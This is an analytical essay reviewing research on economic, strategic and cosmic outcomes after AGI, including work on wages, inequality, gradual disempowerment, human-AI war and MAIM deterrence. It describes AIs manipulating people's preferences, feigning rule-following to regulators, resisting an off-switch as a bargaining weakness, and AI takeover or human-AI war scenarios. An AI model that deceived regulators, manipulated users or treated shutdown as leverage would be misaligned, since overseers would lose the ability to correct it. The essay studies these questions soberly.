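The results so far assume that nobody can take a settled system by force. How safe this assumption is depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how many resources it takes to seize something compared with defending it. Sandberg assumes that owners are safe because they could destroy their resources rather than surrender them. Suppose a system holds 100 units of resources and an invasion uses up 30. An invader who captures the system intact gains 70. If the owner can destroy 80 first, the invader captures only 20 and loses 10 overall. Sandberg notes that this threat works only if the invader wants the resources. It might not deter a locust that doesn't mind if they are destroyed.

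A reader who replied to Carlsmith's talk online put the chance that defence dominates in space at "perhaps like 80%". The reader argued that attackers would have to use a lot of resources to travel so far, so whoever arrived first could stay fairly safe by devoting a small fraction of its resources to defence. But the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack, and protecting them could take a lot of resources.

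The reader used the 80 per cent figure to estimate that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. This assumes that locusts cause no loss when defence is strong. But strong defence also protects whatever the locusts claimed first, so it helps good values only if they did well in the race. If locusts had taken half of all systems, the expected loss would be 80 per cent of one half plus 20 per cent of everything, or 60 per cent.

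Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that space warfare favours defenders. Their confidence surprises him, though he says he is no expert on the physics of space settlement. Nobody has fought a war between stars, so any estimate of who has the advantage depends on guesses about technology that does not exist.

A defensive advantage might also stop protecting the slower side. In the example with separate starts, the faster side eventually surrounds the slower side's ball. By the time the faster side has spread 200*D* from its home, it holds about 62 times as many resources. That puts the slower side in danger if an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win, but if an attacker needs a hundred times as much, the slower side is safe until the faster side has spread about 234*D*. In endless space, the faster side would eventually overcome any fixed defensive advantage,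 if it could use its distant resources in the attack. The expansion of the universe might prevent this by limiting the resources it could ever collect.

Strong borders would not help against a weapon that destroyed everything. Another reply to Carlsmith mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy the matter it reached. If a small group could trigger it, everyone else's safety would depend on policing that group wherever it went.

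### Preventing the race

Carlsmith proposes restricting competition before locusts become powerful. A strong enough authority could forbid anyone to create agents with locusts' values. It could also limit space settlement, reproduction, new technology or military power.

He finds this remedy frightening too, and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. The authority might become totalitarian, or it might protect itself as guilds and monopolies do, by keeping out newcomers, and so end discovery and experiment. To last, it would also need something close to lock-in. It could survive few lapses, because a ship that escaped at nearly the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch.

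Whether the remedy is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks it might be less bleak than it sounds. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and defeat their rivals. If every sufficiently intelligent agent that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. Their world might also be full of variety, as different strategies rose and fell. But he thinks the chance of a terrible outcome is too high to allow unlimited competition, and concludes that the best futures would need considerable restraint, at least on locusts.

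### Sharing the universe with aliens

An audience member pointed out that a civilisation which suppressed competition at home might later meet aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose or be drawn into an arms race, but he guesses life is so rare that no other civilisation is close enough to meet.

Hanson and his colleagues take a different view in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), which models "loud" civilisations, meaning those that expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. In this "grabby aliens" model, such civilisations appear at random places, spread at the same speed until they meet, and prevent new civilisations from arising in their territory. The model needs only three numbers: how steeply the chance of a new civilisation rises with time, how common civilisations are and how fast they spread.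 The paper estimates each to within roughly a factor of four.

The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. If life has to pass through several very unlikely steps, the chance that it has completed all of them rises as a power of time. With six steps, the chance is 2⁶, or 64, times as high after ten billion years as after five. Most civilisations should therefore appear later than ours. Loud aliens would explain why we appeared early, because once they have filled the universe, no young civilisation can arise and see an empty sky.

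In the long run, the model predicts a universe divided into large territories with no empty space between them. Suppose two civilisations start 2 billion light years apart and spread at half the speed of light. Ignoring cosmic expansion, they meet halfway after 2 billion years. If one starts 400 million years late, the border is 100 million light years closer to the late starter's home. This is a definite forecast of a large-scale steady state, but it assumes borders stay where they form, which requires strong defence. It also covers only the size and position of the territories, not what their owners would do with them.

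The evidence is hard to interpret because it is mainly that we have seen no sign of expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts much of the model but argues that machines might spread without collecting enough energy for astronomers to notice. An empty sky would then be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Even in Hanson's own 1998 model, a wave of settlers could already have passed through this region and left our solar system untouched.

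Some observations could help distinguish these possibilities. Hanson's 1998 model predicts a wall of new settlement at some distance from Earth, as well as debris from settlers who had passed nearby. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* recommends looking for faint signs of technology and for alien objects, and mentions a proposal to search existing images of the Moon.

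## A market in which AIs do the work

Most economists assume that ownership is clear and protected by law, unlike in space, where settlers would own whatever they reached first and could defend. Under that assumption, standard theory gives fairly definite answers about what people would earn and who would end up rich if AIs could do every job. Those answers also depend on a handful of other assumptions, and economists who wrote about this case in 2025 and 2026 disagree about several of them.

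### The ceiling on wages

Suppose an accountant can check 20 invoices an hour, and an AI can check each one for 50 cents in computing power. No employer would pay the accountant more than $10 an hour. If better software cut the AI's cost to 5 cents an invoice, the most an employer would pay would fall to $1 an hour. The accountant might earn even less if many other accountants wanted the work.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work, each using a fixed amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that only computing power and human skill are scarce. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, because the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Other work is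 supplementary, and his examples include hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics.

In this model, AIs end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could not keep pace with the rest of the economy. People might have some supplementary jobs to themselves, but those jobs have a wage ceiling too. If receptionists' pay rose above the cost of an AI receptionist, hotels would switch to AIs.

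The ceiling on wages does not rise as the economy grows, so workers' share of total income shrinks. Suppose AIs would need 10 units of computing power to do all the work people do. If the economy has 10 units, people earn at most half of all income. If it has 990, they earn at most 1 per cent, even if their wages have not changed.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. At that upper figure for the brain, the computers would match only a thousand people. To match everyone alive, computing power would have to grow about eight-million-fold, or double 23 times. An AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, in which case workers' share would fall sooner.

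A small share of income need not mean poverty. Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If some workers moved to an island without AI, they would produce as much as they did before AGI. If they had been earning less than that on the mainland, their move would raise total output, and competitive markets would already have moved them. Even a wage of $1 an hour would buy as much food and clothing as $10 does now if AI made both ten times cheaper. But the proof covers only total wages, and one person's wage can drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task that only people with their skill could do.

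The islanders would also need land and energy, which the proof leaves out. If AIs multiply until each earns only its running cost, as Hanson expected, they could bid up the price of both. Suppose each islander produces $100 worth of goods a day on a plot that costs $20 a day to rent. If an AI company offers $150 a day for the plot to put up solar panels, an islander who rents can no longer make a living. One who owns the plot can lease it out and be better off. Restrepo accepts that wages might fall for this reason, but he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy. He also points out that wages and rents together would still rise, but that increase would not help people who own nothing.

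### Saving and ownership

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. So far, machines have needed workers to use them, and a worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer. As capital accumulated, its returns therefore fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Advanced AI and robots would remove this limit because they could do the work without people.

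Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how readily firms replace workers with machines. If it is below 1, production mostly requires both, and if it is above 1, machines can largely take over. The table applies the standard formula to an economy where capital initially earns a third of all income and wages start at 1.

| Capital per worker | Capital's share, elasticity 0.5 | Wage | Capital's share, elasticity 2 | Wage |
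|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial level | 33% | 1 | 33% | 1 |
| 4 times | 11% | 1.8 | 50% | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 0.5% | 2.2 | 83% | 4 |
| 10,000 times | 0.005% | 2.2 | 98% | 34 |

Most studies of the past estimate that the elasticity is below 1. With an elasticity of 2, workers in the table still become 34 times richer, though they receive only 2 per cent of all income. Workers in Restrepo's model do worse because extra computers no longer make them more productive once AI can do their jobs at a fixed cost.

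When nearly all income comes from capital, a group's future share of total wealth depends on how much of its income it saves and what return it earns. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and both earn 40 per cent a year. The first saves an eighth of its income, so its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The second saves three quarters, so its wealth grows by 30 per cent. For nearly six years, the first group spends more than the second. After 20 years, the first group's wealth has grown 2.7-fold, but the second's has grown 190-fold, so the first holds about 1.4 per cent of the total.

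The shares would be the same if both groups saved everything but the first earned 5 per cent a year and the second earned 30 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect both saving rates and returns to differ. The fastest-growing companies are often private and closed to small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

They describe the likely result with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, they think the coefficient for income might settle around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If saving rates and returns differ, the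 coefficient would keep rising.

Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They can now grow quickly by importing machines for workers who have few. Trammell and Patel credit the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with observing that this source of growth ends once machines can run without workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with.

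Trammell and Patel conclude that, unless the rich become unusually generous, a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. If the second group in the example saved all of a 30 per cent return, taxing five sixths of it would slow the growth of the group's wealth to 5 per cent. The tax would have to be global because investors could otherwise move their machines elsewhere.

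In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that capital's share could rise a long way without approaching 100 per cent. Investors stop building machines when the return no longer makes up for waiting and for the machines' loss of value. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and machines earn 30 per cent at first. As machines accumulate, the return falls towards 10 per cent but never below it. If investors want 4 per cent for waiting and machines lose 5 per cent of their value each year, investors need only 9 per cent, so they keep building and workers' share falls towards zero. If machines lose 20 per cent a year because better ones keep replacing them, investors need 24 per cent. They stop when capital has roughly doubled, and its share settles at about 42 per cent.

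Albrecht argues that the rapid progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. This may well slow the transition, but the argument is weaker for the very long run, because if AI technology eventually matures, machines will keep their value longer and investors will accept lower returns. Albrecht also mentions limits on land, which would remain, but scarce land would mostly enrich landowners. His objection still exposes a gap in Restrepo's model, which assumes that computing power grows without limit and does not explain why anyone would keep paying for it.

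He also warns that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as they and machines still complement each other. In the table, with an elasticity of 2, a tax that held capital to 4 times its initial level instead of 100 times would leave wages two thirds lower than they would be without the tax.

### Whether AIs would buy anything from people

People sometimes compare a future with AGI to a world of humans and ants. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe the hopeful version, based on comparative advantage, in which even a vastly superior being gains from trade because its time is limited.

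Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or 10 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one chip for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. Both gain if the AI trades one chip for two of the person's meals. The AI gets two meals in the time it would take to cook one, and the person gets a chip by giving up two meals instead of ten.

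*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a fixed amount of money circulates among several agents. Each agent chooses a fixed share of its money to spend on each of the others and a fixed share to spend on producing things for itself. The movement of money is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each agent's holdings settle at a long-run average, and each agent wants to maximize its long-run benefit per round. Buying from others has a hidden cost, since the money comes back only if they buy something in return.

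Suppose two agents, A and B, trade with each other. If A spends a share *p* of its money on B's products, and B spends a share *q* on A's, then A ends up with *q*/(*p* + *q*) of all the money. Suppose also that there is one dollar in total, and that each agent gets a benefit of 1 per dollar spent on its own products and 1.5 per dollar spent on the other's. If they buy everything from each other, each holds half the money and gets 0.75. If A switches to buying only its own products while B keeps buying from A, A gradually collects all the money and gets 1. B has the same incentive to switch, but if both do, each gets only 0.5, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

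Cai and colleagues prove that trade between two agents requires each to benefit at least twice as much from the other's products as from its own. If the other's products were worth 3 per dollar, for example, each agent would get 1.5 from trading and only 1 from hoarding, so trade could last. Even then, an equilibrium without trade remains possible, because an agent that buys from someone who never buys back loses all its money.

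Their result about superintelligence concerns two powerful AIs and two people. They assume that any buyer gets more benefit per dollar from either AI than from either person. An AI would therefore do better to buy its own products than to buy from people, because its own products are worth more to it and it keeps the money. Since the AIs never buy from people, people would never get back any money they paid the AIs, so they don't buy from the AIs either. In every equilibrium of this four-agent economy, the AIs bring people no benefit, although the paper's abstract claims this only for "some equilibria". The proof works even if the AIs' products are only 1 per cent better per dollar, so it does not really depend on superintelligence.

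The theorem conflicts with comparative advantage because it assumes that a dollar always buys the same benefit. In the example with chips and meals, people could lower the price of their meals until an AI got more from a dollar spent on human cooking than from cooking for itself. The theorem's condition would then fail, and trade could begin. Prices in Cai and colleagues' model cannot adjust this way. They also leave different types of products to future work, and comparative advantage needs at least two. Their theorem is therefore weak evidence that people and AIs would not trade. Even if people and AIs did not trade, people could still trade among themselves, much like the workers on Restrepo's island.

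But comparative advantage may not protect wages either. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, points out that it depends on an AI having to give up one task to do another. The AI's owner can start another copy instead. If an hour of the AI's time costs $1 and produces a hundred meals, a person who cooks ten meals an hour earns ten cents. Kulveit thinks wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of today's minimum wage without contradicting the theory. Dealing with a slow human cook might then cost more than the cook's work was worth, so the AI's owner wouldn't hire one.

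Ten cents would still buy ten meals, which is all the person could have cooked alone, and would now buy ten chips as well. The low wage hurts the person because it makes rent, and anything else that AI has not made cheaper, harder to afford.

### Redistribution and the second welfare theorem

Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. According to the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade in competitive markets. Suppose one family owns all the AIs and everyone else owns nothing. The government could give every citizen shares in the AIs and then let them trade, without having to run the farms or set the price of bread.

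It could also leave the family with half the shares, or nearly all of them, and the market would work equally well. The theorem is therefore of little use for forecasting, because it allows every efficient division of wealth and gives no reason to expect any particular one. It also assumes a government willing and able to redistribute.

One condition of the usual proof is that producers gain no advantage from size. AI companies already fit this condition poorly, because they pay once to train a model and can then copy it for almost nothing. In *Post-AGI Economies* (June 2026), Perrier argues that superintelligent agents would also undermine conditions that economists rarely had to worry about with people.

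One of these is that people's preferences don't change while the plan takes effect. Suppose the government hands out shares on Monday and the markets open on Wednesday. On Tuesday, an AI that understands people extremely well persuades half of them that they want its companionship more than anything else, and they later sell their shares to pay for it. Every sale is voluntary, but the outcome is not the one the government planned. Economists would also struggle to measure how much harm the AI has done, because it has changed the preferences they would use to measure it.

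AIs' own preferences might be just as unstable, since an AI that rewrites itself may want something different afterward. Perrier also hypothesizes that an advanced AI might hold several sets of preferences at once. If it chose computing power over money when dealing with a regulator, but money over computing power in the same deal with a customer, no single ranking would describe what it wanted, and the government could not tell which transfer would satisfy it.

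AIs could also create new agents and new markets after the government had drawn up its plan, so the plan would cover the wrong participants and goods. An AI much better at strategy than its regulators could appear to follow the rules while doing something else. And some rights might matter so much to their holders that no payment could make up for losing them, in which case the government would have to protect those rights directly.

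Perrier proves that the usual method can confirm that prices, transfers and rights will produce the planned outcome only if seven conditions all hold. These conditions include settled rules about whose welfare counts, limits on manipulation, control over self-modification, and regulators who can detect cheating. Markets might still reach a good outcome when the conditions fail, since Perrier does not rule out other methods of proof. A very large number of small agents would help with one technical condition, because their individual irregularities average out, but would not stop manipulation.

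### Institutions that no longer need people

Redistribution also requires a government that still acts on people's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, companies and cultures might stop serving people even if no AI seizes power. People influence these institutions partly through votes and what they buy, but also because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and competition would push them to hand more roles to AIs.

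A government's budget shows how the incentive could change. Suppose it collects 80 per cent of its revenue from workers and the rest from companies. If half the workers went on strike, it would lose 40 per cent of its revenue. After automation, it might collect 1 per cent from workers and 99 per cent from companies that run on AI. The same strike would then cost it half a per cent. Restrepo similarly observes that the whole economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but would hardly be affected after AGI. He presents this as a loss of meaning and purpose, but workers would also lose bargaining power.

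*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also concludes that replacing labour with AI weakens society's incentive to care about people and helps those who already hold power keep it. One institution's drift away from human interests could reinforce another's. Companies that no longer needed workers could pay for campaigns against taxing AI, and AIs that wrote most of the news could make those campaigns more persuasive. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes the end of this process as an existential catastrophe and argues that it could happen without any single breakthrough in AI.

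One reply is that people without economic power can still have political power. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote and governments pay their pensions. But they live in countries that still depend on most of their other citizens, so we can infer little from their example about a country that depends on none. A stronger reply is that people would see what was happening and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. People who lost their jobs early would still have votes, and might use them to restrict AI or claim a share of its profits. That would work only if they acted before they lost their influence, and if their country could withstand falling behind others that had no such restrictions.

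*Gradual Disempowerment* makes a reasonable case that markets and governments could gradually become less responsive to people's interests, but it does not show how fast this would happen or how strong the opposing forces would be. To predict the outcome, a forecaster would need to know how much of people's influence depends on their work, and how quickly they could replace work with another source of influence, such as shares in AI companies that they could not legally sell.

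In a later essay, Kulveit extends this concern to economics. He thinks most economic models of the world after AGI are irrelevant or misleading, because they silently assume that the world's basic structure will stay the same. They usually treat AIs as capital that people own, although AIs might own capital themselves and spend money on their own goals. They also take human preferences as given, although AIs might influence people as easily as parents influence a five-year-old. If a forecast relies on ten such assumptions, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6 per cent.

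An economist who commented on the essay largely agreed, and said that reviewers and journal editors prefer small changes to familiar models. Another commenter asked which conclusions would fail, since models that predict explosive growth or a shrinking share for labour, for example, don't seem to depend on whether AIs are consumers. Kulveit answered that *Capital in the 22nd Century* rests on unstated assumptions that he considers very unlikely, and named Korinek as an economist who avoids such mistakes. Trammell and Patel do state some of their assumptions, and say they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model if AI makes growth depend on capital.

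The commenter is right that an assumption matters only if changing it would change the conclusion, so the 0.6 per cent figure is too low for many forecasts. The prediction that labour's share will shrink survives most of Kulveit's objections, but they undermine the prediction that today's most patient investors and their heirs will own nearly everything. If AIs can own capital, the group in the earlier example whose wealth grows by 30 per cent a year might consist of AIs, and all human investors together might hold the remaining 1.4 per cent. Even that share would be worth something only if someone with enough power enforced people's claim to it.

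## Balance of power and deterrence

Within a country, courts and police enforce property rights. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the organisers' account of the July 2025 workshop, describes the best current plan for life after AGI as basically to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". Between countries, there is no higher authority to enforce anything. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler, not chaos. They have long studied small numbers of powerful rivals in anarchy, so their theories might also apply to a few superintelligent AIs, or to a few states that each command one.

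### Coalitions against the strongest

Weaker states often unite against one that threatens to dominate them, as Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia did against Napoleon. Suppose three powers, A, B and C, have strengths of 45, 30 and 25, and the stronger side always wins a war and absorbs what it conquers. A could defeat either of the others alone, but together they have 55. A might try to divide them by offering C part of B's 30. C should refuse unless it gets at least 25, because otherwise A would have more than half of the total and could conquer C next. That leaves A with at most 5, which may not be worth a war. All three powers can therefore survive even if each would like to rule alone.

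This protection fails if A becomes stronger than B and C combined. If A's strength grew by 25 per cent while theirs stayed the same, it would reach 56 and no coalition could stop it. A coalition can also fail earlier, because B and C would each prefer the other to do the fighting. An AI that improved quickly might pass the threshold before its rivals agreed on who should do what.

A single state has often ruled all of China, but this has been much rarer in India and continental Europe. Levine and Modica, who built an evolutionary model of competing states, attribute the difference to the influence of outsiders. Mongolia's population was less than half a per cent the size of China's, while central Asia's was about 5 per cent the size of India's and England's was about 8 per cent the size of continental Europe's. In their model, one state dominates less of the time as outsiders gain influence.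 No outsiders could interfere in a contest for the whole Earth, so the same reasoning suggests one winner would be more likely. But a comparison of a few regions is weak evidence, since they also differ in geography and many other ways.

### Whether anarchy ends in a world state

Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that anarchy will eventually end itself. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, which would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. He thinks people and groups struggle for recognition from others, and that anarchy turns this struggle into ever more destructive wars. In his account, each stage of history responds to the instability of the one before. A system of states becomes a society of states, then a world society, then a system of collective security, and finally a world state.

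*Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation* offers some support for the idea that war drives political union. In its simulations, war is at least 2.5 times as likely as the prospect of economic gain to lead polities to unite. But polities that unite because of war usually have an outside enemy, and the last states to merge into a world state would have none. They would have to unite out of fear of war with each other. Nuclear weapons have given states good reason to fear war since 1945, and so far the great powers have relied on deterrence instead of forming a common government.

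Wendt could answer that eighty years is a short time. His argument would still be weaker for AIs, because they might not care whether anyone recognises them. If they don't, only the growing destructiveness of war would push them to unite, and that might just as well produce a lasting stalemate.

### Bargains that beat fighting

Most disputes between states never become wars, because war destroys things that the two sides could have shared. The political scientist James Fearon set out an influential model of this in 1995. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore at least as good for both as war. The range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting,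 so more destructive weapons leave more room for a deal.

The model doesn't determine where in that range the two sides would settle. It also makes war look irrational, so political scientists have had to explain why wars happen. One reason is that the sides may disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, each will demand at least 0.6, and no split can satisfy both. With these costs, no deal is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 per cent.

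### When power is about to shift

Two sides can also fight when they agree about everything. Suppose the prize yields 1 in every period and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, so the prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. The winner of a war keeps the prize forever, and each side loses 0.5 once by fighting. One side, B, has a 40 per cent chance of winning now but only a 10 per cent chance from the next period onwards.

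If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.5 = 3.5. If it waits, the most A can give it immediately is this period's whole yield of 1. From the next period on, A could expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.5 from fighting and would accept nothing less, so B could get at most 1.5, which is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 now. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 1.35 = 2.35 to B, which is less than the 3.5 it expects from fighting, so it attacks.

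Both sides know that a permanent 60–40 split would be better than war now, since A would get 6 instead of an expected 5.5, and B would get 4 instead of 3.5. But B can't rely on A to keep to the split, because A could expect 8.5 from breaking it in the next period. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The problem would disappear if A could prove that it would keep its promise, which might be possible for programs that can read each other's source code.

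The outcome changes if B declines more slowly. The table spreads the same fall in B's chances over six steps and shows how much A has to hand over in each period to make waiting as good for B as fighting.

| Period | B's chance of winning | Value of fighting to B | Amount A hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 35% | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.0 | 0.65 |
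| 5 | 20% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 15% | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 7 onwards | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

In the first period, B receives 0.8 and expects 3.0 in the next, which is worth 2.7 now. The total is 3.5, the same as B would get by fighting. A can concede this much early on because it will hold 95 per cent of the prize later. The slow decline keeps the peace, but B still ends up with very little.

The prospect of greater losses from war can also prevent the attack. In the original example, if each side would lose 1.2 in a war instead of 0.5, fighting at once would be worth 2.8 to B, while waiting could be worth as much as 2.98. Whether B attacks therefore depends on how suddenly power shifts and how much a war would destroy.

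### War between people and AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out vastly stronger AIs because they would have no need to bargain with us. He argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between people and AIs.

Humans and AIs could easily disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to turn a score on an AI test into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars between them to learn from. Each side might also bluff. Goldstein worries that many people will assume AIs can never be more than docile servants, which implies that humanity is certain to win. If each side expected fighting to lose it the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize, these people would demand at least 90 per cent. An AI that put its own chance of winning at 30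 per cent would demand at least 20 per cent. Together they would be demanding more than the whole prize, so they could not make a deal.

People would also be in B's position if AI capabilities kept growing, especially if they grew in sudden jumps. Israel attacked for this reason in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Some compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and one that people allowed to improve itself a little would be stronger.

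Even after a war starts, the two sides might want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to show restraint too.

Human enemies have often managed this using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, limits that both sides recognise without discussing them. Examples include a shoreline and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. But AIs may have no civilians or cities of their own, so a promise to spare each other's civilians would gain them nothing. Their data centres might also stand inside human cities.

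Goldstein proposes better tests of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and more trade between people and AIs. He also suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that there would be a border to respect. A cap would address the commitment problem most directly, but someone would have to enforce it, and a state that feared its rivals might be tempted to cheat.

AIs might differ among themselves as much as states do, and a conflict might be fought between coalitions that each include both people and AIs. Goldstein would encourage such divisions by giving AIs rights within existing states, so that they identify with those states instead of with an AI government. This could make a war between humanity and AI less likely, but states that use AI could still go to war with each other.

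### Attack and defence on Earth

The offence-defence balance affects how many powers can survive. Suppose an attacker needs twice the defender's strength to win. None of the three powers, with strengths of 45, 30 and 25, could then defeat another alone. But if a power that struck first needed only half its victim's strength, even the weakest could defeat the strongest, and each would have reason to attack before the others did.

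AI could favour attackers in some areas and defenders in others. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also warn that AI might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which now survive by staying hidden, or make missile defence good enough to stop a counterattack.

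Hidden launchers matter because nuclear peace depends on countries being able to retaliate. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack. On average, ten would survive, and at least one almost certainly would. If AI helped the attacker find launchers and cut each one's chance of survival to 0.1 per cent, the chance that any would survive would fall below 10 per cent. The attacker could thus undermine deterrence without building more weapons.

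### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence for the period before superintelligence exists. They argue that a state racing to build it would put its rivals in danger, because the state might gain a decisive strategic advantage if it kept control of its AI and might endanger everybody if it lost control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expected this, none would race to build it. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and claim that it already exists between the leading AI powers.

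Rivals could spy on a project, secretly corrupt its training runs, openly attack its cooling or power systems with computer viruses, or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. To prevent a wider war, they recommend that states agree on what each kind of attack means, keep large data centres away from cities and allow inspections. AI inspectors might check a site and report only whether it was building a dangerous system, without revealing trade secrets.

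Whether the threat deters a state from racing depends on how reliably rivals could stop its project and how much it would lose if they did. Suppose the state would gain 100 from success and lose 2 if its project were sabotaged. It could expect to gain from racing unless rivals stopped more than 98 per cent of attempts. If they also punished the state by inflicting losses of 1,000, a 10 per cent chance of being stopped and punished would be enough to deter it. Nuclear deterrence relies on this sort of punishment, while most forms of sabotage in the MAIM proposal would only make the project fail.

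In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, doubts that rivals could reliably stop a project. He repeats several objections from an earlier essay he wrote with two colleagues. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They see no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A state might also reach superintelligence before its rivals acted, and then be able to prevent their attack. They fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

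Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

Rivals would also need to know what was happening inside a project. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They think spying on most AI companies would require only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack. That may be true today, but a state that expected sabotage would have good reason to improve its security.

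In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that deterrence works only if states believe that their rivals take superintelligence seriously, would act against it, and would either succeed or start a total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Mowshowitz also doubts that sabotage would gain rivals more than a few months, and expects sabotage to become harder as AIs do more of the work and check it for errors.

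In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that September. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because none would passively accept a rival turning its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think the right precautions could turn this impulse into a stable system of deterrence. This reasonably answers the charge that MAIM would create a dangerous standoff, since the danger might exist without it. But it does not show that sabotage would succeed often enough to deter a state that hoped to gain permanent dominance.

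Mazarr, who wrote after that reply, proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also avoid falling far behind, protect and disperse its data centres, and prepare society for attacks and accidents involving AI. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single advance letting one country dominate the other.

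The two proposals assume that power will shift at different rates. Mazarr expects something like the slow decline in the table, where the sides can keep making deals, while Hendrycks and colleagues fear a sudden drop like the one that made B attack. Mazarr accepts that leaders might behave dangerously if they believed a sudden shift was coming, even if they were wrong. A forecaster would therefore need to know both how fast power will shift and how fast leaders think it will.

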